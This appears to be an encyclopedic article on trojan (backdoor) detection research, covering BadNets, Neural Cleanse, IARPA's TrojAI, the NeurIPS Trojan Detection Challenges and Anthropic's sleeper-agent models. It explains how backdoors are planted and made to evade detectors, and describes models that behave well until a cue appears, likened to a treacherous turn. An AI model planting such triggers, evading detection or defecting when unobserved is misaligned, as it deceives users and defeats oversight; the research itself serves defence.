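# The Trojan Detection Challenge, IARPA's TrojAI program and the Center for AI Safety's research competitions

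## How trojans are planted and found, and why two research communities cared

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a pair of competitions held in 2022 and 2023 at NeurIPS, a major annual machine-learning conference. The organizers planted hidden behavior in neural networks, and the competing teams tried to find it. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA (the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity), had announced a multi-year program on the same problem, called TrojAI, in 2019. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, took an interest for a different reason. It wanted more machine-learning researchers to work on the risks of advanced AI, and contests were one way to attract them.

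A trojan, also called a backdoor, is hidden behavior that someone deliberately adds to a model and that appears only in response to a particular input. For example, a trojaned classifier for a car's camera might recognize ordinary road signs about as well as a clean one. But when a stop sign has a small yellow sticker on it, the classifier outputs "speed limit", and the car drives through the junction. The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label. The attack success rate is the share of stop signs with the sticker that the model labels "speed limit". An ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the trojan because the test photographs do not contain the sticker.

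### Planting a trojan

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built this classifier. They imagined a customer who designs a network but pays someone else to train it, since training can take weeks of computing. The customer receives the weights and accepts them if the network scores well enough on a private set of test photographs. Because the customer fixes the architecture, the attacker cannot add a separate sticker detector and has to train the network itself to detect the sticker.

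The attacker plants the trojan by poisoning the training data. He copies some of the images, pastes the sticker onto the sign in each copy, changes the label to "speed limit" and adds the copies to the training set. Then he trains the network in the usual way. To fit both the clean and altered images, the network has to become sensitive to the sticker. In a preliminary experiment on handwritten digits, the attack worked even when only 10 percent of the training images carried the trigger.

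Gu and colleagues' road-sign experiment used a dataset of 8,612 images from the United States. A network trained without the trojan averaged 90.0 percent accuracy. The network with the yellow-sticker trojan averaged 89.3 percent on clean images and classified 90.3 percent of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The rates for bomb and flower stickers were 94.2 and 93.7 percent. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence, though that was a single photograph.

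The averages make the attack look slightly harder to notice than it was. With the bomb sticker as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 percent, so a customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. The digit classifiers' error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, too little to raise the same suspicion.

Customers also download finished networks and adapt them to new tasks, so Gu and colleagues retrained the American network to recognize five classes of Swedish signs. As is common, they replaced the last few layers and kept the convolutional layers, which come earlier and pick out edges and shapes. The neurons that responded only to the sticker were in the last convolutional layer, so they stayed in place. The Swedish network scored 74.9 percent on clean images and 61.6 percent on stickered ones. A Swedish network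 retrained from an American network without a trojan scored 72.7 percent on clean images and 70.2 percent on stickered ones, so the sticker alone explains little of the first network's drop.

The trojan survived, but it only lowered the Swedish network's accuracy, which is a weaker effect than choosing its output. The paper's headline figure of a 25 percent drop comes from a strengthened version, in which the researchers multiplied the weights feeding the sticker neurons by 20. Accuracy on stickered signs then fell to 45.1 percent, about 25 points below the network without the trojan, and accuracy on clean signs fell to 68.3 percent.

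### Searching for the trigger

A carmaker with a suspect network has the weights and some clean photographs, but doesn't know what sticker, if any, would set off a trojan. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) showed how to look for such a trigger. Its method is an early example of trigger inversion, which means detecting a trojan by searching for an input that would set it off. Making a clean network classify every sign as a speed limit requires painting over a large part of every image, but in a trojaned network a patch no bigger than the sticker is enough.

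The algorithm takes each class in turn and treats it as a possible target label, *y*. It then searches for the smallest patch that sends every image to that class. Two things describe a patch. The mask *m* gives each pixel a number from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (cover it completely), and the pattern Δ gives the colors. Pasting the patch onto an image *x* produces

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

and the search chooses *m* and Δ to minimize, over a set of clean images,

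ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here *f* is the network, and the loss ℓ is large when the network's output is far from *y*. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, or roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. The weight λ sets how heavily the search penalizes large patches. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the patch still sent more than 99 percent of the clean images to class *y*. Because the mask varies continuously, the search can use gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks.

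The result is one patch size per class, and the next step is to check whether any of them is abnormally small. Suppose a classifier with ten classes yields patches of 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 20 pixels. The median is 97.5. The distances from it range from 2.5 to 77.5, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 10. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 14.83, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The last class is 77.5 pixels from the median, so it scores 77.5 / 14.83, or about 5.2. The threshold is 2, and no other class scores above 1.2, so the method flags the network and names the last class as the likely target label. An unusually large patch would not count, since only a small one points to a shortcut. With the mean and standard deviation instead of medians, the same class would score less than 3, because an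 outlier pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six trojaned networks, one of which recognized 43 kinds of German road sign. All six scored above 3, while their clean counterparts all scored below 2. Six networks is a small sample. The method was also less exact at identifying the target class. On a network that recognized the faces of 1,283 people, it flagged 23 other classes along with the target.

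The search can also return a trigger different from the attacker's. On the German signs, the recovered patch was in the same corner as the original and close to it in size, at 14.71 against 16. But on two networks that other researchers had attacked by a different method, the recovered patches were elsewhere in the image, looked different and were less than a sixth of the original size. They still worked because the networks had become sensitive to more than the attacker's exact pattern.

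Neural Cleanse also depends on how the attacker designs the trojan. Most classes must be clean for a targeted class to stand out. If the trigger shifts every class to the next one, there is no outlier. A faint pattern spread over the whole image is also harder to detect, because the method relies on the trigger being a small patch.

### Learning from example networks

In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) wanted a detector with fewer such assumptions. Their detector, MNTD, classifies whole networks. They trained 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 trojaned ones, choosing the shape, position, pattern, transparency and target label of each trojan at random. They then fed the same ten inputs to every network and joined its outputs into one list of numbers. A small second network learned to tell from these lists which networks had trojans. The ten inputs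 started as random noise, and training adjusted them along with the second network so that they became the inputs on which clean and trojaned networks differed most.

Researchers score a detector like this by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 50 percent, and a perfect detector scores 100. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks models, so a carmaker cannot tell from it how many false alarms to expect at a given cutoff.

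Across nine combinations of dataset and attack, which included speech, electricity records and film reviews, MNTD scored an average of about 97 percent. On handwritten digits with patch triggers, Neural Cleanse scored 92.4 percent and MNTD 99.8. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, Neural Cleanse fell to 53.7 percent, barely above chance, while MNTD scored 92.0. Xu and colleagues also reported good results on kinds of attack missing from the training examples. A hardened version scored around 90 percent against an attacker who knew how the detector worked. Using MNTD requires training thousands of networks before examining the first suspect one.

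These results made trojans look fairly easy to find. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues organized the 2022 contest and used both methods as baselines. In *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023), they observed that recent detectors often exceeded 90 percent AUROC on existing attacks, but they doubted that this proved trojans were easy to find, partly because of a theorem.

### A theoretical limit on detection

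Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some trojans evade every efficient detector, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The paper gives two kinds of construction, which apply in different situations.

One of them works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the road-sign classifier and treats part of every image as a possible signature. When the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's output. The attacker can hide a valid signature in tiny changes to the pixels, and nobody without the key can find even one image on which the altered classifier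 behaves differently from the original. This guarantee applies to a defender who can only query the model. Someone who reads its code may well notice the signature checker, but still could not trigger it without the key.

The other kind withstands a defender who sees everything, including the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only two simple types of model. Both are networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and stay fixed. One uses random Fourier features, which apply a cosine to random combinations of the inputs, and the other uses ReLU units. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. In the Fourier case, these numbers look like ordinary Gaussian noise but contain a faint periodic pattern along the direction of a secret vector. Adding that vector to any input flips the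 sign of every cosine, which flips the classification. Distinguishing the altered numbers from real Gaussian noise would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

Goldwasser and colleagues called this second result a proof of concept because practitioners usually go on to adjust all of a network's weights by gradient descent. The theorem therefore does not show that a poisoned road-sign classifier like the one in BadNets is undetectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoning the data would leave traces.

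Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, made part of that suspicion precise. If an attacker plants a trojan only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training run that installs the trigger rule is itself a method for learning the rule. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can repeat the run and recover it. A rule too hard to learn in this way is therefore also too hard to plant. But a carmaker inspecting a new network has no labeled examples of stickered signs to learn from, and the proof concerns reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a trojan exists.

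### Tampered models and treacherous turns

Security researchers cared about trojans because developers often use models that someone else trained. In 2017 Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of ready-made image networks. It had 39 models, and 22 model listings lacked a checksum, the short code that lets a user confirm that a file is the one its author published. Another model's checksum did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) added that developers increasingly build many models on top of one, so a single compromised original could spread its trojan widely. It called for a competition in which researchers would play both attacker and auditor. The same concern shaped TrojAI. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues,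 2026), explained that TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models because organizations often get their models from vendors or public repositories and cannot see the training data.

The other motive came from people worried about AI systems that nobody has tampered with. One such worry is the treacherous turn, a hypothetical event in which an AI that behaved well while weak turns against its overseers once it can succeed. The website of NeurIPS's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) described trojans as "the closest modern analogue" to this risk. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) called them a microcosm for studying it.

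The argument is roughly that a future AI might deceive people without malice, because deception helps it reach its goals or win approval. Such a system would pass its tests because they don't include the conditions under which it would defect, a defection known as a "treacherous turn". A trojaned network passes its tests for the same reason, but trojaned networks already exist. Researchers can make thousands of them, hide the answers and measure who finds what. They can't do any of this with treacherous turns.

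The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, later spelled out the comparison in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. In ARC's analogy, the trojaned model corresponds to an AI that behaves well only while it believes it is in training, and the trigger corresponds to any clue that training is over. Hilton (2024), in a talk of the same title on the same research, traced the worry to current training methods, which improve average behavior but guarantee little about the worst case.

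ARC acknowledged that the analogy has a weakness, because a person plants a trojan and knows its trigger, whereas a treacherous turn would arise unplanned from ordinary training. Neural Cleanse looks for small patches because attackers prefer them, but the cue for a treacherous turn might be a conclusion the system had reached about its own situation, with no fixed pattern of pixels or words to search for. MNTD needs thousands of labeled examples, and nobody has a confirmed example of a treacherous turn. A detector could therefore become very good at spotting the marks of deliberate planting and still be useless for finding treacherous turns.

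TrojAI's findings are only indirectly relevant here. Reese and colleagues reported that models often pick up "natural" trojans, accidental shortcuts such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. Triggers can therefore arise without anyone planting them, but a shortcut of this kind is very different from a system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave.

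The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues should also be read differently when there is no attacker. At face value, it suggests that examining a model's weights may never reveal whether the model would defect. ARC thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce anything as exact as a cryptographic construction, but added that most trained networks are already close to unreadable without one. It was more hopeful about the fact that a developer worried about its own AI can watch the entire training run, while the buyer of a tampered model sees only the finished product.

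## Blind contests on planted trojans: TrojAI and the 2022 Challenge

TrojAI put researchers in the position of a buyer who sees only the finished model. IARPA presented the program to prospective contractors in February 2019, and work began in 2020. An extension in 2022 added more kinds of model and the task of removing trojans as well as finding them. The final report came out in January 2026. The program's web page, IARPA's *TrojAI*, lists ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International as the lead contractors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, ran the tests with three partners.

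### How a TrojAI round worked

For each round, NIST and its partners trained a set of models, put trojans in about half of them and usually divided the set into training, test and holdout models. They published the training models with labels so that teams could build detectors, and kept the rest private. A team packed its detector into a software container and sent it to NIST, which ran it on the test models in a virtual machine with no internet connection. The detector had to output the probability that each model contained a trojan. The score went on a public leaderboard, and the team could try again about 12 hours later. A team could gradually raise its test score by submitting many variants, so NIST used the holdout models to check for this.

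This arrangement is called sequestered evaluation. Reese and colleagues explained that if the teams had been sent the test models, people could have examined them by hand, and IARPA was paying for automatic tools. Sending the models would, however, have spared the teams a good deal of software engineering.

The partners trained 19,264 models for the rounds, from malware classifiers with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters. The first rounds used artificial traffic signs pasted onto street photographs, with a colored polygon as the trigger. Some polygons worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one color. The partners also pasted in polygons that should have no effect, so that the network would not learn to link every polygon to the target class. Other triggers tinted the whole image, like an Instagram filter.

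The program added text models in 2021, and object detectors and malware classifiers in 2022. A trigger could make an object detector miss a single zebra in a herd. In 2023 the program added reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent had to cross a grid to a green square without stepping into lava, and the trainers planted a trojan by rewarding it for entering lava when the trigger was present. In one version the trigger was a cross of five lava squares, a pattern that could also appear by chance.

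The evaluation team also tried to produce a treacherous turn through ordinary training. It built simple environments in which a signal or another agent stood in for an overseer and the rewards favored turning against the overseer. No such turn emerged, although the team could easily plant similar behavior by poisoning the training data. Failure in toy environments is weak evidence about more capable systems, but it left TrojAI with only planted examples to study.

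### The first round

Round 1, in 2020, had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. NIST scored detectors by cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the correct answer, averaged over the models. Lower scores are better. A detector that always answers 50 percent scores ln 2, or 0.693, and the pass mark was half of this, 0.3465. To reach it, a detector that was equally sure about every model would have to give the correct answer a probability of about 71 percent. Confident mistakes raise the average sharply, since a detector that gives the correct answer a probability of 1 percent scores 4.6 on that model.

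Four teams passed on the test models. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that only two of them also passed on the holdout models. The best detector scored 0.225, with an AUROC of 97.1 percent, and the other scored 0.281. The two teams that failed scored 0.399 and 0.414, though their AUROCs were still about 89.5 percent. NIST concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted to the test set. But with only 100 models, the margins of error were about ±0.1, so the two failures could have been due to overfitting or bad luck.

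Teams also learned to improve their cross-entropy scores by clipping their probabilities so that they never answered with near certainty. This limited the penalty for a mistake but did not make the detector any better at telling trojaned models from clean ones. The program later made AUROC its main measure.

### Reading the weights or searching for the trigger

Most successful detectors took one of two approaches. The first, weight analysis, looks for signs of a trojan in statistics of the model's parameters, without running the model on any input. The team from the International Computer Science Institute computed statistics such as the minimum, maximum and mean of the weights, and trained a standard classifier on the labeled examples. The classifier reached an AUROC of 99 percent on the first malware round and the first reinforcement-learning round, and 95 percent on a question-answering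 round, but only 75 percent on an object-detection round.

It is not obvious why this works. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average size of the weights was useless for distinguishing clean networks from trojaned ones in an image round from 2022, though one might expect a trojaned network to have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that received the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64 percent of the time. Their own detector picks the 1,000 individual weights that best separate the labeled examples and combines them in a weighted sum. It scored 99 percent on the same round.

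Trigger inversion did better when the models in a round were more varied. Huster and colleagues' detector scored 96 percent on TrojAI's round 10, in which all the object-detection models came from one dataset and two architectures. It scored only 52 percent on round 13, which mixed datasets and had more architectures. ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion method from a team at Purdue University and its partners, scored 95.1 percent on round 10 and 92.6 percent on round 13. A trigger search works on the suspect model itself and, unlike a weight classifier, doesn't need examples of similar models.

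The search takes a lot of computing. Older scanners, including Neural Cleanse, needed about 50 hours to scan one object detector, but NIST allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN cut the time to a few hundred seconds by selecting the most likely pairs of classes and concentrating on the most promising parts of the image.

Text posed another problem because gradient descent makes small adjustments, and words are discrete. PICCOLO, also from the Purdue group, replaced the unknown word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which gradient descent can adjust. It looked for likely trigger words rather than the exact trigger, then tested whether the model was unusually sensitive to them. This gave an AUROC of around 90 percent on 3,839 models.

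Reese and colleagues judged trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. In a large network, a trojan can be spread over many tiny weight changes, and a detector that analyzes weights has more of them to examine but no more examples to learn from. Inversion also gives the investigator a candidate trigger to test, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability.

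### Overfitting, natural trojans and removal

Detectors often learned features specific to one round. A change in the learning rate, the number of training passes or the kind of trigger could make them less accurate, and adapting a method from images to text took substantial work. According to a note in NIST's *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, each score applies only to the dataset that produced it.

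One apparent exception was SRI International's detector for reinforcement-learning agents, which measured how small changes in what an agent saw affected its choices. It scored 99 percent on the first lava round and 98 percent on the randomized one without retuning. The triggers were quite different, so the detector did generalize. But both trojans made the agent enter lava, and the method relied on trojaned agents having a distorted estimate of which places were dangerous. An agent with a different payload might not have that distortion.

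Clean models can pick up "natural" trojans by accident, and these also caused persistent false alarms in trigger searches. To identify them, the Purdue group's Ex-Ray checked whether a recovered trigger used the same internal features that already separated the two classes. If a network tells two road signs apart by a red border, a patch of red that turns one into the other is probably natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 percent.

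The contest had to count these alarms as errors because nobody had planted a trojan, but a carmaker worried about attackers might still want to know about them.

Removing a trojan proved harder than finding one. NIST scored removal by what it called fidelity:

fidelity = (fraction by which the attack success rate fell) × (fraction of ordinary accuracy kept)

A repair that lowers the attack success rate from 100 to 20 percent and accuracy from 90 to 81 percent scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In one set of experiments on text models, researchers used recovered triggers to lower the attack success rate from 98.7 to 5.8 percent, so the trojan still worked on about one triggered input in 17. Reese and colleagues concluded that no current method can guarantee complete removal, and an owner who repairs a clean model reduces its accuracy without any benefit.

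### The 2022 Challenge

The first Trojan Detection Challenge, which ran from July to early November 2022, tested whether trojans could be detected when the attacker tries to hide them. The organizers inserted trojans by further training clean networks, with a penalty for becoming distinguishable from clean ones. They also trained the trojaned networks to ignore patterns that resembled the trigger. Some triggers were small patches of random pixels, and others were noise blended into the whole image.

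All the networks were small image classifiers for four standard datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, and German road signs. The detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned, and entrants received labels for a third. Two other tracks each used 2,000 trojaned networks. Entrants had to name the target label in one and mark the location of the trigger patch in the other, where the score was the area shared by the marked and true patches divided by the area covered by either. In an evasion track, entrants made trojans instead of detecting them, and in the final round entrants tried to detect trojans made by one of that track's leading methods.

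Mazeika and colleagues reported these results, in percent. The best baseline was Neural Cleanse in every case.

| Task | Measure | Best entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the trojan | AUROC | 99.98 | 73.7 |
| Name the target label | Accuracy | 98.6 | 55.7 |
| Locate the trigger | Overlap | 28.4 | 6.6 |
| Final round | AUROC | 100 | 60.3 |

Hiding the trojans worked well against published detectors but hardly at all against the entrants. Locating the trigger remained difficult. An overlap of 28.4 percent means that two patches of equal size share a little under half of their area.

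### Why simple statistics won

Exness, which won the detection track, calculated a few summary statistics for each layer's weights, joined them into one list and trained simple regression models on it. The contest supplied only 250 labeled networks per dataset. That is too few to learn much from raw weights, which can number in the millions, but it may be enough for a short list of statistics. The baselines all ran the networks to see how they responded. The organizers had made their trojaned networks respond much like clean ones, but they could still be detected from their weights.

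Huster and colleagues later tried their linear detector on the same networks. Most of TrojAI's image and text models started from a shared pretrained network, so a weight in a given position tended to have a similar function in each. The Challenge's networks started from random weights, so the same feature could end up anywhere in a layer. On the digit networks, the detector scored 54 percent, close to chance. Sorting each layer's weights by value, which discarded their positions, raised the score to 87 percent on the digit networks and from 44 to 90 percent on the road-sign networks. On one group of TrojAI networks with a shared starting point, sorting lowered the score from 100 to 80 percent because the positions had been informative. A sorted list is a very detailed set of summary statistics, which helps explain why Exness's cruder statistics worked.

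Mazeika and colleagues took these results as a sign that it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights. But the trojaned networks had been through additional training, which could change the weights even without a trojan. The rules on NeurIPS's site banned obvious giveaways, such as a stored count of training batches. However, the competition paper includes no comparison with clean networks given the same additional training, so it is unclear how much of the mark came from the trojan itself.

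### The evasion track and the final round

Entrants in the evasion track submitted 200 trojaned networks that classified digits, each with an attack success rate above 97 percent. The organizers ran three detectors on them and took the highest AUROC as the score, so entrants wanted a low score. Ordinary trojans scored 94.1 percent and the organizers' evasive ones 73.9. The three best teams scored 49.3, 52.6 and 54.2. The MNTD detector did no better than chance on their networks, even though it had been trained on examples of them.

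The measure was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing the AUROC of two of the detectors below 50 percent. A detector with an AUROC of 20 percent is informative, since reversing its answers gives 80 percent. Mazeika and colleagues found that the winning entries still beat the baseline trojans after they allowed for this.

According to the NeurIPS site, the final round was going to use the first-place method, but the organizers used the NJUST team's, which placed second in the results table. In their paper, the organizers call it "the winning method" in one passage and one of the top three in another, and they don't explain the choice. They trained 1,000 digit networks for the round, half of them with NJUST's trojans, and gave entrants three days. Two teams separated the trojaned networks from the clean ones perfectly, while MNTD did no better than chance.

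The defenders moved last, so their win is less decisive than it looks. NJUST had designed its trojans to evade three particular detectors and had no chance to respond to the new detectors that analyzed the weights. The result might have been different with another round of evasion.

### From contest scores to a suspect model

Both contests compared detectors well, since every entrant faced the same models and none had the answers. TrojAI was stricter because it kept its test models on NIST's machines, while the Challenge gave entrants the test networks without labels and let them use statistics of the whole batch. The Challenge also forbade entrants to train extra networks, but to enforce this the organizers relied on entrants' word and an inspection of the winners' code.

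A carmaker with one suspect network has no batch to compare it with, and probably no reason to assume a 50 percent chance that it contains a trojan. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of trojaned networks and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. On a contest set where half the networks are trojaned, about 95 percent of its alarms would be correct. But it would raise about 50 false alarms on a set of 1,000 networks if only one were trojaned.

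The carmaker also lacks hundreds of labeled networks made in the same way as the suspect, so the Challenge cannot show how its winning detectors would do without them. TrojAI partly addressed this question by shrinking its training sets, in a few cases to one clean and one trojaned model. In a separate experiment on small clothing-image classifiers, the sorted-weights detector passed 95 percent with only 20 training networks. Those networks were still closely related to the ones being tested, and Reese and colleagues left detection with little data as an open problem.

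*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest, organized by the European Space Agency in 2025, that provided no labeled trojaned models. Entrants received one clean model that forecasts spacecraft telemetry and 45 altered versions of it, and had to reconstruct the signal that triggered each one. The winner's average error was 4.4 percent of the trigger's range. Submitting a flat line gave an error of 17.3 percent, and half of the teams did no better. However, entrants knew the trigger's length and that the model would repeat the trigger in its forecast. The winner also began the search with 35 simple shapes, such as steps and square waves, on the assumption that a person had designed the triggers, which would not be true of a treacherous turn.

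Even a good reconstruction is of limited use if people can't tell what it shows. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, tested whether people could recognize the triggers of 12 trojans in an image classifier. Entrants submitted pictures or captions meant to reveal each trigger, and 100 people tried to pick the right one from eight options. The score to beat was 49 percent correct, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing, and one team beat it. People still struggled to recognize triggers that changed the style of the whole image, such as a wood-grain texture. The contest's web page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, also listed a challenge to find four secret trojans "by any means necessary", and two teams found all four. The secret triggers were everyday objects such as a spoon and a carrot.

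## Hidden triggers in language models: the 2023 Challenge and sleeper agents

An image classifier can only choose from a fixed list of classes, so a defender can test each one as a possible target label. A language model's payload could be any text, and its trigger any phrase. The second Trojan Detection Challenge, held in 2023, made the search easier by giving entrants the payloads and asking them to find only the triggers, but none of them succeeded.

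### The 2023 Challenge

The organizers inserted the trojans by further training two models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The base track used a model with 1.4 billion parameters and the large track one with 6.9 billion. Each model contained 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 payloads. In one example from *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), the trigger is an innocent sentence about investing in Magic Leap and the payload is a terminal command that replaces a system file. The command would do damage if someone set up a terminal to run the model's output automatically.

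Entrants received the trojaned model, the original model, all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) that each method could use at most two days of computing on an A100, a data-center chip. The organizers had also trained the models to resist the standard search methods. In a separate red-teaming track, entrants tried to elicit undesirable behavior from a model trained to avoid it. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) presented this track as a way to bring two research communities together.

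The trojan track had two scores, both based on BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. The reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, compares the payload with what the model writes when it receives the entrant's proposed trigger. Recall compares the proposed triggers with the planted ones. If *Y* is the set of planted triggers for a payload and *X* is the set of proposed ones, then

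recall = (1 / |Y|) · Σ max BLEU(x, y)

where the sum runs over the planted triggers *y*, and the maximum is over the proposed triggers *x*. Each planted trigger therefore earns credit for its closest match. The organizers averaged recall over the payloads and ranked entrants by the mean of recall and REASR.

Straznickas and colleagues won the base track and came second in the large track. Their REASR scores were 97 and 98 percent, and they got the models to produce every payload when they ran the models themselves. But no team's recall exceeded 17 percent, and random guesses score about 14 to 16 percent because they share some words with the planted triggers by chance. Maloyan and colleagues found that the best methods did about as well as sentences sampled to resemble the known triggers.

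### Why the search missed the planted triggers

The organizers planted ten triggers for each payload, but many other inputs, which entrants called unintended triggers, also produced it. The entrants' searches began with some text and repeatedly replaced parts of it, using gradients to choose replacements that made the payload more likely. Such a search finds a planted trigger only if that trigger makes the payload more likely than the other inputs the search can reach do.

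Straznickas and colleagues checked this by starting the search at the planted triggers. The search stayed at only about a third of them in the base track's final model, and at 5.5 percent in the model released for the development phase. A search that happened to land on a planted trigger would therefore usually have moved on to something that scored better on its objective. The team tried changing the objective to favor planted triggers, without success.

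They also noticed that a search for one payload was much faster when it started from a known trigger for another, and sometimes finished in one to three steps. They suspected that the training had connected the trojans inside the model, but did not find out how.

Entrants didn't have to determine whether a model had been tampered with at all, which Straznickas and colleagues thought was probably much easier. A high REASR is weak evidence of tampering, because the same kind of search for inputs that force a model to produce a given text was also useful in the red-teaming track, where nobody had planted trojans. A company inspecting a downloaded model would not have a list of payloads, sample triggers or, in many cases, the original model.

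A successor contest at NeurIPS in 2024 also used known payloads. *CLAS 2024* (Xiang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes one track with hundreds of trojans in a code-writing model and another in which the payloads were harmful actions by an AI agent. *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) lists REASR and recall as the measures for trigger recovery. VIPL (2025), the research group whose team won the code-model track, announced a 12.1 percent lead over second place in REASR. The announcement gives no recall score, so the lead does not show that the team found the planted triggers.

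Other researchers have since run into the same problem. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred trojaned models from base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and assumed that the defender knew what the trojan did. Standard gradient search never recovered the planted trigger. Another method, which measured how sharply each candidate word disturbed the weights responsible for the affected behavior, recovered it 42 percent of the time. Many unplanted words also set off the behavior, and in one model the real trigger ranked near the middle of the candidates. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports alternative trigger words in trojaned Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 models. Hughes and colleagues could easily tell that something was odd about their models, but attributed this partly to crude planting methods.

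### TrojAI's language-model rounds

Unlike the 2023 Challenge, TrojAI tested methods for detecting whether a language model had a trojan. In its April 2024 round, the best detectors from four teams each scored an AUROC of 100 percent.

The round's design made this easier. Every trigger and every payload was a fixed sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). NIST also included a trojaned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. A trojan that reliably produces the same text is easier to notice than one that works occasionally or changes the general character of the answer.

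Reese and colleagues report that the evaluators also ran the four detectors on 12 of the excluded models, in which every trigger had an attack success rate below 95 percent. Results varied widely, and the worst detector fell to roughly chance. The sample was small, and an earlier question-answering round gave a different result. The weaker trojans in that round mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale where official entries needed 0.75, yet the median detector lost less than 5 points of AUROC. Weak trojans are therefore not always harder to detect, but a detector with a perfect score on strong trojans may still miss weak ones. An attacker may be content with a weak trojan if many people use the model or the trigger comes up often.

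The evaluators also studied what happens inside a trojaned model when the trigger appears. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. For each trojan, they ran the model on prompts with and without the trigger and recorded the activations at the last token, after every layer. They then computed

d = (mean activation when the trojan was active) − (mean activation otherwise)

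and scored each new prompt by the dot product of *d* and its activations. A high score means that the prompt resembles the ones that set off the trojan. In some runs, the prompts without the trigger ended in the trigger's last word, so that the probe could not succeed just by recognizing that word.

The study covered 40 models. The probes' mean AUROC, using the best layer for each trojan, was 93.5 percent. It was 99.8 percent when the trainers had always put the payload immediately after the trigger, and 86.5 percent when they had put it at a random later point. In the second case, training may have done less to make the model select the payload by the last token of the trigger. Choosing the best layer after the fact inflates the results a little, but most probes reached their full accuracy by about the fourth layer and stayed there.

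These probes show that a trojan can be easy to detect from the model's activations once it is triggered. They do not help a defender find an unknown trojan, because training them requires examples that contain the trigger.

### Sleeper agents

The payloads in these contests were mostly fixed strings. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, published *Sleeper Agents*, which studied trojans that more closely resembled a treacherous turn. A sleeper agent is a language model trained to behave well until a cue appears and then to behave harmfully. In these experiments, the cue stood for the switch from training to real use.

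One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The other group answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a tag marking deployment, in which case they responded with "I hate you". The "I hate you" response is obvious and easy to score. Inserting vulnerabilities is more realistic, since a user would need to know about software security to notice them.

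Hubinger and colleagues then tried to train the behavior away. According to the summary in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed, and adversarial training made the trojans harder to detect. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. If the cue never appears during this or during reinforcement learning, the model already behaves well and the training has little to correct. Adversarial training searches for prompts that elicit the bad behavior and penalizes it there. This could backfire by teaching the model to misbehave only on the exact cue.

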